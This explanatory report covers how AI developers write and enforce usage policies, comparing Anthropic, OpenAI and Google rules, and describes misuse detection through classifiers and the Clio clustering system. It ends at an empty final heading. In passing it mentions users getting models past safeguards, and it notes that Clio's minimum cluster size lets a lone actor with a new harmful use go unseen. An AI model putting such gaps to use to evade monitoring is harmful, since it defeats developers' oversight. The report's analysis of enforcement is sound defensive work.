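# How AI developers decide which uses of their systems to prohibit, and how they enforce the decision

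## What a usage policy is and who is bound by it

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is a binding document in which the developer of an AI model lists what others may not do with the model. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and sets the terms of access, such as OpenAI for the models behind ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. A user who breaks the policy can lose their account.

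Developers prohibit some uses only after customers have taken them up. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) begins on 26 February 2021, when the company "clarified the impermissibility" of tweet and Instagram generators, programs that used its text model to write social-media posts. The word "clarified" suggests that customers had already built such programs, or had asked to, under rules that did not plainly cover them. OpenAI revised the document again that August to address code generation. An unanticipated use is one that the developer had not considered when it wrote its rules, whether or not the use does any harm.

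Drugs and machines are sold for particular purposes. A regulator approves a medicine for named conditions, and although doctors also prescribe medicines for other conditions, anyone can look up the approved uses. A general-purpose model has no such list because it takes ordinary language as input and can produce almost any text or program. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), the Stanford researcher Kevin Klyman calls the 3D printer the nearest analogue. Public libraries that offer one have banned the printing of ghost guns (home-made firearms without serial numbers), sex toys and swastikas, but have not tried to list everything a visitor may print.

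Even a stated purpose may soon stop matching how people use a system. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, under its service terms, does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition, yet reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week. Many of those people are presumably not seeking a diagnosis, but OpenAI can hardly tell in advance which ones are.

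So developers allow uses by default and list the exceptions. All 30 policies that Klyman studied also contained a general ban on unlawful content, so a use that isn't listed may still break the rules.

### Four things a usage policy is not

The list of prohibited uses is binding because it is part of a contract or licence. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate the usage policy by reference, and anyone who opens a personal Claude account accepts Anthropic's *Usage Policy* as part of the company's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Of the 30 developers in Klyman's sample, 15 put their restrictions in general terms of service, ten in a separate policy document and five in the model's licence. Listed uses are prohibited for everyone the policy covers, but many developers also name high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, that they allow only under conditions such as review by a qualified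 person.

A developer publishes a model card alongside a model to describe its test results, its intended uses and the uses the developer considers out of scope, but the card has no such force. Microsoft's card for Phi-2, a small language model in Klyman's survey, placed production use without evaluation out of scope, yet Microsoft released the model under the MIT licence, which permits any use. Cards are much more common than policies among open-weight models, those whose files anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the repository Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a card for 498 of them and a reference to a usage policy for 106.

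A usage policy binds the user and is distinct from a model behaviour policy, which governs how the model responds. Developers put a model behaviour policy into effect through training, for instance by having people rate answers until the model learns to refuse certain requests, or through a classifier, a program that labels requests and answers as violating or not. A model behaviour policy usually covers more than a usage policy. Klyman notes, for example, that many developers train their models to answer politely without forbidding customers to generate impolite text. A model can therefore refuse a request that the usage policy allows, or fulfil one that it prohibits. Anthropic tells users that a blocked request does not by itself mean they have broken its policy, and a user who persuades a model to design a weapon has still broken it.

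Large customers can sometimes negotiate their own terms. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, and OpenAI grants individual partners exceptions that apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI's latest policy revision did not remove permissions already written into a customer's agreement, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). Since the public rarely sees these contracts, a reader of the published policy may think a use is prohibited when some customer has permission for it. Klyman raises this possibility for weapons manufacturers.

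Finally, laws differ from usage policies in that they bind people who haven't agreed to them. The two also overlap only in part. Of the 127 kinds of prohibited use that Klyman found, a little over 40 concerned potentially illegal content such as fraud or malware. Developers chose to restrict the remaining two-thirds or so for other reasons. Governments have also begun to regulate usage policies. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but Klyman found nothing in it that requires them to enforce those policies or to prohibit any particular use. China's rules of July 2023 go further and require providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service. Chinese guidance from February 2024 adds 31 risks that developers must prohibit,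 including subversion of state power.

### The chain from developer to end user

A developer's model may reach users through several other companies. An intermediary, such as a reseller or a model router, passes users' requests directly to the model. A deployer builds a product on the model, such as a tutoring app, and offers it to others. Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who submits inputs: people using its own apps, businesses using its API, customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of products that include Claude.

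But a pupil using the tutoring app has probably signed nothing with Anthropic, so the obligation has to pass through the deployer's contract. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers on Vertex, Google's cloud AI platform, required the customer to comply with the policy and to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its own customers and end users did too (Anthropic, 2024). A deployer that published the rules and acted on complaints would probably have met this requirement, even if some end users ignored the rules. Anthropic's terms for schools make compliance a condition of use for the customer "and its Users".

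Some companies pass on a developer's rules by republishing them, and the copies can go out of date. Thomson Reuters hosts an older version of Anthropic's policy that bans political campaigning and lobbying outright, which the current policy does not. Databricks, a data-software company, has included in its documentation OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), a version that OpenAI replaced in November 2026. A customer who consults such a copy may be following rules that the developer has dropped, or missing ones it has added.

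Cloud providers add their own rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Responsible AI Policy* (2025) covers these third-party models, and its *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* allows a model's seller to attach further terms. A company that builds on Claude through Bedrock may therefore have to follow two lists of prohibited uses, AWS's and the seller's. AWS also forbids the company to let others use the service for anything on AWS's list.

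Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for intermediaries, which let third parties access its models directly, but not for deployers, whose applications only use a model to power their own features. OpenAI gives no reason, but a plausible one is that a tutoring app's users are likely to ask for a narrower range of things than a router's users.

Klyman objects that usage policies shift responsibility onto people who are often badly placed to bear it. Meta's licences for its Llama models require users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the models. A ban on self-harm content may be a fair demand on someone who wants to spread such material, but it makes little sense for a person in distress who turns to a chatbot for help. Klyman expects corporate users to comply because they avoid legal risk, but he doubts that a policy changes the average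 individual's behaviour much. If he is right, the text of the policy matters most for deployers, and its effect on individuals depends almost entirely on how the developer enforces it.

### From draft to review

Developers keep revising their usage policies after release. OpenAI's policy changelog has 14 entries between February 2021 and October 2026, and Anthropic has committed to revising its policy as it learns about "unanticipated risks".

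A prohibition typically passes through six steps. Before release, the developer drafts a list of prohibited uses based on the harms it can foresee. After release, it detects uses that the list missed. Anthropic, for example, says it regularly updates its policy to reflect what it learns about how people use its models. The developer then decides whether to ban each newly found use, set conditions on it or leave it alone. If it decides on a rule, it has to write one that users can follow and give them time to adjust. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes a month before they took effect. The developer enforces the rule by filtering requests, sanctioning accounts and limiting who gets access. Later, it reviews the rule and may narrow or drop it.

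Enforcement can come before a written rule. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

### Thirty policies in 2024, and what has changed

Klyman's census of 30 developers' policies, as they stood in April 2024, is the most detailed baseline for what developers put on their early lists of prohibited uses. Nineteen of the developers were based in the United States, and 12 released the weights of their main model. Klyman read each policy line by line and noted every distinct prohibited use, taking his categories from the developers' own words. He then reread all the policies and marked a category as present only where the wording was nearly identical. The resulting table shows which of 127 categories were present in each developer's policy.

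Misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 of the policies, as did harassment or abuse. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children came next, with 21 each. Only nine developers named political content, eight named medical advice, seven named weapons, seven named surveillance and four named eating disorders.

More policies named disinformation than child sexual abuse material, which Klyman takes as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. That may be so, but his data suggest a simpler explanation. All 30 policies banned unlawful content. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so a developer could prohibit it without naming it, whereas a good deal of disinformation is lawful and has to be named to be prohibited.

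The policies also varied in how many of the 127 categories they contained. Anthropic's contained 69, Cohere's and OpenAI's 46 each, and Meta's and Stability AI's 44 each. The policy of Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, contained 14. The Technology Innovation Institute's, in Abu Dhabi, contained the fewest, with six.

To compare developers in pairs, Klyman calculated the share of the 127 categories that both policies banned or neither did. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against each of six other developers whose models AWS distributed, including Cohere, which means it differed from each of theirs on at least 51 categories. Anthropic had 69 bans and Cohere had 46, so they shared at most 32. High scores are less informative. The Technology Innovation Institute, with six bans, and the American company Together, with seven, would agree on at least 114 categories, a score of 0.90,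 even if they had no bans in common.

The number of prohibitions in a policy shows how much the developer spelled out, not how permissive the policy is, and it depends partly on who is counting. When Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of five developers in November 2025, their summary table listed only Anthropic and OpenAI as restricting surveillance and law enforcement uses. Yet Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, which Davidson and colleagues mention in their text.

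With that caution, some of the 2024 gaps have closed. Writer's *Acceptable use policy* now bans weapons, face databases built from scraped images, predicting crime by profiling, and content that encourages eating disorders. xAI had released its open-weight model Grok-1 without a usage policy, but its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) was in force by January 2025. The company's current rules, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), ban weapons of mass destruction and "nudifying" real people. The table shows which developers ban two of the rarer categories by name.

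| Developer | Weapons, 2024 | Weapons, latest policy | Eating disorders, 2024 | Eating disorders, latest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | No | No | No |
| Writer | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) | No policy for Grok-1 | Biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons only | No policy for Grok-1 | No |

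Google's policy, last modified in December 2024, still has no weapons clause, although its bans on violence and illegal goods would cover many of the same requests. At least one developer has loosened its rules on political content. Anthropic was among the nine developers with an explicit ban in 2024, but its policy now forbids deception, voter suppression and disruption of elections, but not ordinary campaigning. OpenAI still prohibits campaigning and lobbying altogether.

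## Drafting the list of prohibited uses before release

A developer that has never released a model has no record of how people use its models, so it has to draw up its first list of prohibited uses from existing law, experts' ideas about misuse, tests of the unreleased model, incidents involving earlier systems and other developers' policies.

### What goes into the first list

Existing law is the easiest of these to use. Anthropic opens its policy with a section on illegal activity, which names controlled drugs, human trafficking and intellectual property and then covers every other applicable law. OpenAI appears to have taken some of its wording from legislation. It prohibits "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", and *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, contains almost the same phrase. The Act bans some uses of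 this technology, and a company that sells worldwide may prefer one list for everyone to a separate one for Europe.

For harms that the law covers vaguely or not at all, developers use threat modelling. They work out who might cause a harm, what steps that person would have to take and where the model would help. Anthropic develops its threat models with outside experts, particularly for catastrophic risks such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a broader checklist for the usage policy as a whole. Staff consider physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, harm to individual autonomy, and the likelihood and possible scale of misuse. The company calls this a structured lens rather than a formal grading system, so two drafters using it could presumably disagree about the same use.

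Anthropic then tests the draft against the model, a process it calls policy vulnerability testing. Outside specialists in fields such as terrorism, child safety and mental health identify areas of concern. Testers write difficult prompts on those subjects and compare the model's answers with the policy. Anthropic uses the results to revise the policy, the model's training and its detection systems. Before the 2024 US election, for instance, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated voting information. It then added a banner directing users to authoritative sources.

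Tests of new features can also reveal possible misuse before release. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, Anthropic built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. For weapons and cyberattacks, Anthropic works with governments and companies to measure uplift, the help a system gives a wrongdoer beyond what is available elsewhere.

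Neither the election test nor the spam test led to a new prohibition, at least in Anthropic's account. This isn't very surprising, because Klyman found that usage policies commonly banned spam already, and the spam test showed that a known harm had become easier to commit. Such testing probably helps developers improve enforcement more than it helps them find new uses to prohibit.

Incidents are a more direct source of new clauses. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) draws on influence operations, weapons development and surveillance that the company had observed over the previous year. A new developer has no such history, but it can read the threat reports that established developers publish. Anthropic has also considered the capability of its "tools for detecting and preventing potential misuse", along with changes in the law and the practical applications of its models, according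 to *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024).

It is harder to tell how much developers borrow from one another. Davidson and colleagues found that all five developers they compared prohibited inciting violence and had some rule against abuse of the platform. These similarities could come from copying, or from similar laws and fears.

### What foreseeability leaves out

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, advises developers in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* to test "intended vs foreseeable unintended use cases" before release. The guidance also gives the firms that build on a model a crucial part in anticipating the risks of their own products. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between intended and foreseeable uses, with legal definitions.

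The Act defines an intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", together with the context and conditions that the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use that departs from this purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Legislators have since amended other parts of Article 3 but left both definitions unchanged.

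These definitions work well for a product with one purpose, such as a ladder, whose manufacturer can foresee that someone will lay it flat and use it as a bridge. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose AI system, which the Act defines by its capability "to serve a variety of purposes". Writing persuasive emails is one of those purposes, and phishing emails are meant to persuade. Unless the developer says which emails it does not intend, it is hard to show that a phisher has departed from the intended purpose. The Act's definition of misuse also does not require harm, so it covers someone who practises Spanish with a coding assistant.

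A usage policy can therefore have legal consequences beyond the contract, because it helps establish what the developer intended. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the hypothetical case of Microsoft forbidding the use of its Copilot assistant to filter job applications. If an employee screened CVs with Copilot anyway, their company might become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". The provisions may also give developers a reason to prohibit a use even when they don't expect to enforce the ban.

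A developer could reasonably have foreseen only some of the uses it fails to list. OpenAI could easily have foreseen the tweet generators of 2021, and better drafting would have dealt with them. Other uses depend on circumstances that do not yet exist when the list is drafted. For example, Anthropic now prohibits seeding the web with sites that pose as independent sources in order to influence the answers of AI systems. This is worth the effort only once many people get their answers from such systems, so a drafter in 2021 could hardly have been expected to foresee it. Consulting more experts before release would help developers catch more of the foreseeable uses, but probably not many more of those that depend on later changes in the world.

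### Anthropic's three tiers

The Anthropic policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 has a tier of universal prohibitions, a tier of uses with conditions and a set of further guidelines. Anthropic's June 2024 policy already separated universal standards from high-risk requirements.

The prohibitions fill 15 sections, one more than in the previous version by the count of Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. They cover:

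- illegal activity, critical infrastructure, computer intrusion and weapons
- violence and hatred, privacy, child safety, and cruel or psychologically harmful conduct
- disinformation, deceptive campaigns, interference with democratic processes, and surveillance, censorship and certain law enforcement uses
- fraud, abuse of Anthropic's platform, and sexually explicit content

Anthropic gives 88 examples under these headings and introduces each set with "This includes". A use can therefore break a rule without matching any example, which gives the company some room to deal with uses it did not anticipate.

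Although these rules apply to everyone, many of them depend on consent or authorisation. Searching a network for vulnerabilities is ordinary security work if the owner has agreed to it, but prohibited otherwise. Other rules apply regardless of consent or authorisation, such as the ban on using Claude to sexualise minors, even in fiction.

The second tier covers uses that can affect a person's health, legal rights, finances, livelihood or access to services. Anthropic lists 11 high-risk areas: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. A business that uses Claude for recommendations in these areas must have a qualified person meaningfully review each one before anyone relies on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, and a licence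 where the law requires one. The business must also clearly tell the person affected that AI was involved, but it need not say which model.

Where the law permits, Anthropic waives human review for a few decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual. For example, an insurer may let Claude pay a claim in full without human review, but a reduced payment requires it.

Separate conditions apply to six kinds of physical action, when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval. The hardware may:

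- move through space that people share
- apply force that could injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on the human body
- control safety systems
- run industrial processes

In each case a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on things such as speed, force and temperature must come from the equipment or from a controller that does not depend on the model, so that a bad output cannot override them. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

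The further guidelines apply whether or not a use is high-risk. For example, a chatbot that suggests recipes to the public must disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in its interface. Anthropic adds rules for products that serve minors and for software in its directories, and it makes users responsible for the actions of agents they build or deploy.

The choice between prohibiting a use and allowing it with conditions is not always easy to justify. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to suggest whom the police should arrest, even if an officer carefully reviews the suggestion. But it allows Claude to recommend refusing someone asylum, subject only to disclosure and review by a qualified person. Both uses can lead to someone losing their liberty, and Anthropic's policy gives no reason for treating them differently.

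### One product in each tier

Suppose a company uses Claude to build a product that explains tenancy law to landlords, such as how much notice they generally have to give. Anthropic exempts general information from its conditions for high-risk uses as long as the product doesn't apply it to an individual's circumstances. If a landlord describes a dispute with a named tenant and asks what to do, the answer becomes legal advice, and a qualified person has to review it first. In either case, a public-facing version would have to disclose that it is an AI.

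The company then adds a feature that ranks people who have applied for a flat. Ranking rental applications is on the list of high-risk housing uses, so someone with relevant training or experience must review the ranking before the landlord acts on it, and applicants must be told that AI helped produce it. The landlord needs this review even to accept an applicant, because the waiver for favourable decisions does not cover housing. A simple filter that removes applications without a required document would probably not need to meet these conditions, because Anthropic exempts fixed rules that don't require the model to judge the individual. The universal rules would prohibit the ranking feature, even with human review, if it marked applicants down for their ethnicity, or scored their trustworthiness from their social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent.

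A third feature tracks tenants' movements through the building's cameras and door records. Anthropic prohibits this unless the tenants consent, but it does not discuss whether a tenant who needs somewhere to live can freely refuse. If the product controlled locks that could confine a person, it would also have to meet the conditions for physical actions.

The same company could therefore offer the legal guide without restrictions, the ranking tool under conditions, and the tracking tool only with consent. A blanket rule for property companies would have treated all three alike.

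### How OpenAI and Google arrange similar rules

OpenAI and Google would reach much the same result for the landlord, but neither has a separate tier for high-risk uses. Both instead write the human-review requirement into a prohibition. OpenAI's policy of 20 November 2026 prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including housing, "without human review". Google prohibits automated decisions in high-risk domains without human supervision if they have a material detrimental impact on individual rights. Both policies would require a human check on the landlord's ranking tool, at least for rejections, but neither requires the landlord to tell applicants about the AI.

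| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of current policy | 12 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 17 December 2024 |
| Arrangement | 15 sections of prohibitions, then conditions and guidelines | Five headings | Four headings |
| High-stakes decisions | 11 listed areas | 12 areas, given as examples | Seven domains, given as examples |
| Condition | Qualified review and disclosure | Human review | Human supervision |
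| Exceptions | Written into particular sections; contracts with some governments | Case by case for approved partners | General clause for education, science, art or public benefit |
| Training other models on outputs | Needs authorisation for any AI model | Prohibited for substitutes for OpenAI's models | Not in this policy |

Anthropic's policy gives deployers more guidance than OpenAI's, since it defines a qualified person and specifies when review must happen. But its conditions apply only in 11 listed areas, so a consequential decision outside them carries no conditions under the policy. OpenAI introduces its areas with "such as" and can therefore apply its rule to others.

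The companies also have different rules for police and security work. OpenAI allows national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses that it has reviewed and approved, a further category between prohibited and conditional uses. Anthropic prohibits the use of its models for criminal justice decisions, except by government customers that have negotiated different terms.

Google's 20 short prohibitions and its exceptions clause leave most of the detail to interpretation. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says Google added exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic uses. A film-maker who wants a violent scene can cite this clause, but cannot know in advance whether Google will accept the argument.

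### A list of bans or a list of permissions

A developer could instead list the uses it permits and prohibit everything else. OpenAI's early rules partly worked this way. Its 2021 guidelines listed "almost always approved uses" as well as disallowed ones, and until October 2022 deployers had to wait for approval after submitting their applications for review. In November 2022, three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI also stopped requiring deployers to register applications and turned to monitoring for violations.

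A list of permitted uses blocks harmful uses that its drafter failed to imagine, because every new use stays off limits until someone has examined it. But it also blocks harmless new uses, which are likely to be far more numerous. Someone also has to examine each proposal, which is possible when a few hundred companies each submit one application, but not when millions of people type whatever they like into a chat window. Review also depends on applicants describing their plans honestly and then sticking to them.

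A list of bans lets people try new uses immediately, but it also permits some harmful ones until the developer notices them. For a widely available general-purpose model, this seems better than requiring prior approval, provided that the developer looks for what it missed. Prior approval makes more sense where the possible harm is severe and the applicants are few. OpenAI still requires it for national security work and for intermediaries, and verification programmes for security researchers and biologists are based on similar reasoning.

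### Bans by purpose, content or industry

Drafters also have to decide what a prohibition should apply to. For example, OpenAI's former content policy for the image generator DALL·E, reproduced in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), defined prohibited uses by image content. It banned images that were not "G-rated", the American film rating for all ages. It also banned politicians, ballot boxes and protests as political content, and the treatment or prevention of disease as health content.

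A moderator can check such a rule by looking at the picture, but a teacher illustrating the history of a protest movement would break it, and so would a clinic making a vaccination poster. A ban based on purpose would allow both uses and still prohibit propaganda. However, the purpose often doesn't appear in the request. A company training its staff to recognise phishing may ask for the same email as a criminal.

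Content rules seem most defensible where the material does harm regardless of why it was made, as with child sexual abuse material. Even content rules usually concern what people do with the content. Klyman notes that developers generally prohibit users from generating toxic text but let them ask a model to classify it, which moderators need to do. OpenAI once had separate policies for content and for use cases, but merged them in February 2023.

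A ban by industry is simple to apply when a company opens an account under its own name, but it would stop an arms manufacturer from using a model for payroll and would not stop an individual from designing a weapon at home. Anthropic now states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". An arms manufacturer may use Claude for payroll but not to design a missile. OpenAI's ban on real-money gambling comes closer to excluding an industry, although a casino could presumably still use ChatGPT to write its staff rota.

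### Rules that protect the developer

Some prohibited uses would mainly hurt the developer. Anthropic's section on platform abuse forbids evading payment, reselling access without permission and training an AI model on Claude's outputs without authorisation. This last practice, often called distillation, involves collecting a strong model's answers and training another model to imitate them, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI's rule also covers help with training, such as using its models to grade another model's answers or filter that model's training data, even if the person doing this never trains a model.

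OpenAI defends the rule on grounds of safety. It argues that a capable model needs safeguards in proportion to its risks, and that training another model on its outputs can transfer the capabilities without the safeguards. This is a serious argument, because a developer's ban on cyberattacks achieves little if its own model refuses to help with one but a copy with much of the same skill will help.

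However, the rule's scope doesn't fit the argument well. OpenAI prohibits training models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. A competitor would break this rule even if it had excellent safeguards. Someone who trained a narrow but dangerous model that didn't compete with OpenAI might not, although other prohibitions could apply. Anthropic's version avoids this gap by covering any AI model, but it also prohibits a hospital from training a small program to sort its letters. Anthropic gives no reason for the rule in its policy, and commercial interest would explain both versions at least as well as safety does.

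Keeping such rules in the usage policy still has practical advantages. Customers can find them in one place, and the same team can investigate distillation and fraud, since both may involve many accounts acting together. Some platform rules are also necessary to enforce the rest of the policy. For example, suspending a user for designing weapons does little if they can open another account.

The disadvantage is that readers cannot easily tell which prohibitions protect the public and which protect revenue. Google has separated them more clearly. An early version of its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* barred customers from using the services to develop machine-learning models, while its prohibited use policy has no such rule. But separating them spreads the restrictions over more documents. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of AI services' contracts, lists at least four documents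 for OpenAI.

OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for attempts to bypass its safeguards. Requiring permission helps a developer tell researchers from attackers, but it also gives the company a say in who may look for its failures.

On balance, rules against evading bans and safeguards belong in a usage policy, while rules on payment and resale fit better in the commercial terms. The training ban could go in either. If OpenAI wants the ban to count as a safety rule, it could apply it only to new models that lack adequate safeguards, though it would then have to judge its competitors' safeguards.

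## Detecting uses that nobody anticipated

Developers use classifiers to look for known kinds of misuse, but classifiers are poorly suited to finding new kinds. A developer typically trains a model to distinguish requests that break a rule from requests that don't. The model then scores each new request against categories the developer has chosen, such as malware or hate speech. A harmful request that fits none of these categories usually gets a low score on all of them. For example, someone who builds websites falsely presented as independent, to sway the answers of AI systems, asks for product comparisons and short articles, which look like ordinary copywriting.

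A developer can give a general-purpose model the whole usage policy and ask it whether a conversation contains anything harmful. This probably catches more variations on known misuse. But the model still judges one conversation at a time, and some uses look suspicious only when someone compares hundreds of similar conversations. Developers therefore also group conversations by topic, investigate suspicious accounts, and learn from users, journalists, researchers and other companies.

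### What OpenAI feared and what it found

OpenAI met this problem early with GPT-3, a language model it opened to outside customers in June 2020. It had designed its guidelines and detection systems for the risks research had predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). They included people who generated spam for dubious medical products and people who role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common.

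OpenAI had also based its safeguards on the misuse it expected. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so it limited the length of GPT-3's outputs. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

OpenAI also admitted that it had taken longer to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy on the subject. A developer that notices a new use still has to decide whether it is a violation, and until then its staff may not know how to respond.

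OpenAI didn't break down the hundreds of cases by type, so it's unclear how common disinformation was compared with medical spam. The count also covers only the cases OpenAI caught, and the company asked what kinds of incidents it might still be missing.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic wrote ahead of the 2024 elections that it expected "surprising uses of AI systems" and was building methods to spot them. That December, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that sorts large numbers of conversations by topic without anyone having to read them. It works in five steps:

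1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Each answer is a "facet". Simple facets, such as the number of messages, need no model.
2. Clio turns one of these answers into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters.
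3. A model looks at examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary that leave out private information.
4. Clio arranges the clusters, of which there can be thousands, into a hierarchy. A cluster about writing a dark comedy might sit under "Writing assistance".
5. An analyst explores the clusters on a map and can colour them by other facets, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

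An analyst using Clio doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. When Tamkin and colleagues ran it on a million conversations, they found clusters of conversations in which people asked Claude to interpret their dreams, act as Dungeon Master in a role-playing game, or model traffic flow. Most unanticipated uses are presumably harmless, like these.

Through Clio, Anthropic also found and banned a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues describe this kind of coordinated misuse as invisible in any single conversation. One request for a keyword-heavy article could come from any small business, but a large cluster of nearly identical requests from many accounts is much harder to explain as legitimate use.

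To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by subject, including in languages other than English. The test did not measure how often Clio would pick out a rare harmful use among thousands of ordinary ones, so it is weaker evidence that Clio can find new forms of misuse.

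### Clio's privacy protections

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model omits private information when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a cluster. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. Finally, a model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. According to the study, this check grades each description from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names.

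Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. They followed 5,000 real conversations through the four layers and found no private information in the final clusters. But they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, are difficult to apply to free text.

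The minimum cluster size also limits what Clio can find. Clio deliberately discards clusters that come from one account, so it may detect a spammer with hundreds of accounts but will miss a single person who has worked out a new way to do serious harm. This is a serious weakness in detecting the most dangerous uses, which may need only one person.

### Clio's successor

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups use the tool for their own studies: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the clusters and counts, according to Anthropic.

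Stanford's researchers studied how people work with Claude, Oxford's studied how people feel while using it, and METR studied how much time it saves programmers. None of the groups set out to find misuse, but some of the resulting categories described violations of Anthropic's rules, such as people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic sent the aggregated results to its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy. It also shared most of the results with the researchers, but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.

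The Stanford group also found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves. People were most likely to bring them to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. These subjects overlap with Anthropic's high-risk areas, so such studies could help a developer see where its conditions matter most.

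Clusters are more useful as leads than as measurements. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that descriptions can "assume the worst", partly because the instructions to the model favour clusters that clearly describe harm. The model may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks it to name a problem in every conversation and doesn't allow the answer "none", it will name one each time. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters.

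The usual way to catch such errors is to read a few of the original conversations, but the tool's privacy rules prevent this, so the researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on it produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

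### How rare a use a sample can reveal

Suppose a new use occurs in one conversation per million, and an analyst draws 250,000 conversations at random, as many as in each of the studies from 2026. The chance that none of them is an example of the use is 0.999999^250,000, or about 78%, so the sample contains at least one example only about 22% of the time.

The analyst would need about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of at least one example. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so 3 million would cost about $1,500 if costs rise in proportion. This is affordable, but one example is not enough because Clio discards small clusters. If the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations, the analyst would need a sample of about 50 million to expect enough examples, which would cost roughly $24,000.

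A large developer could afford that too. But the 50 examples would also have to end up in the same cluster, and Anthropic notes that k-means can group several small topics together. Among 50 million conversations, 50 unusual ones could easily end up in a cluster of thousands and go unnoticed.

Random sampling works well for learning about common uses but is a poor way to find rare ones. For those, a developer would probably do better to select conversations by some criterion, such as whether they involve a newly released feature. Anthropic has used Clio in this way around product launches and major world events, including the 2024 US election.

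### Why most alarms are false

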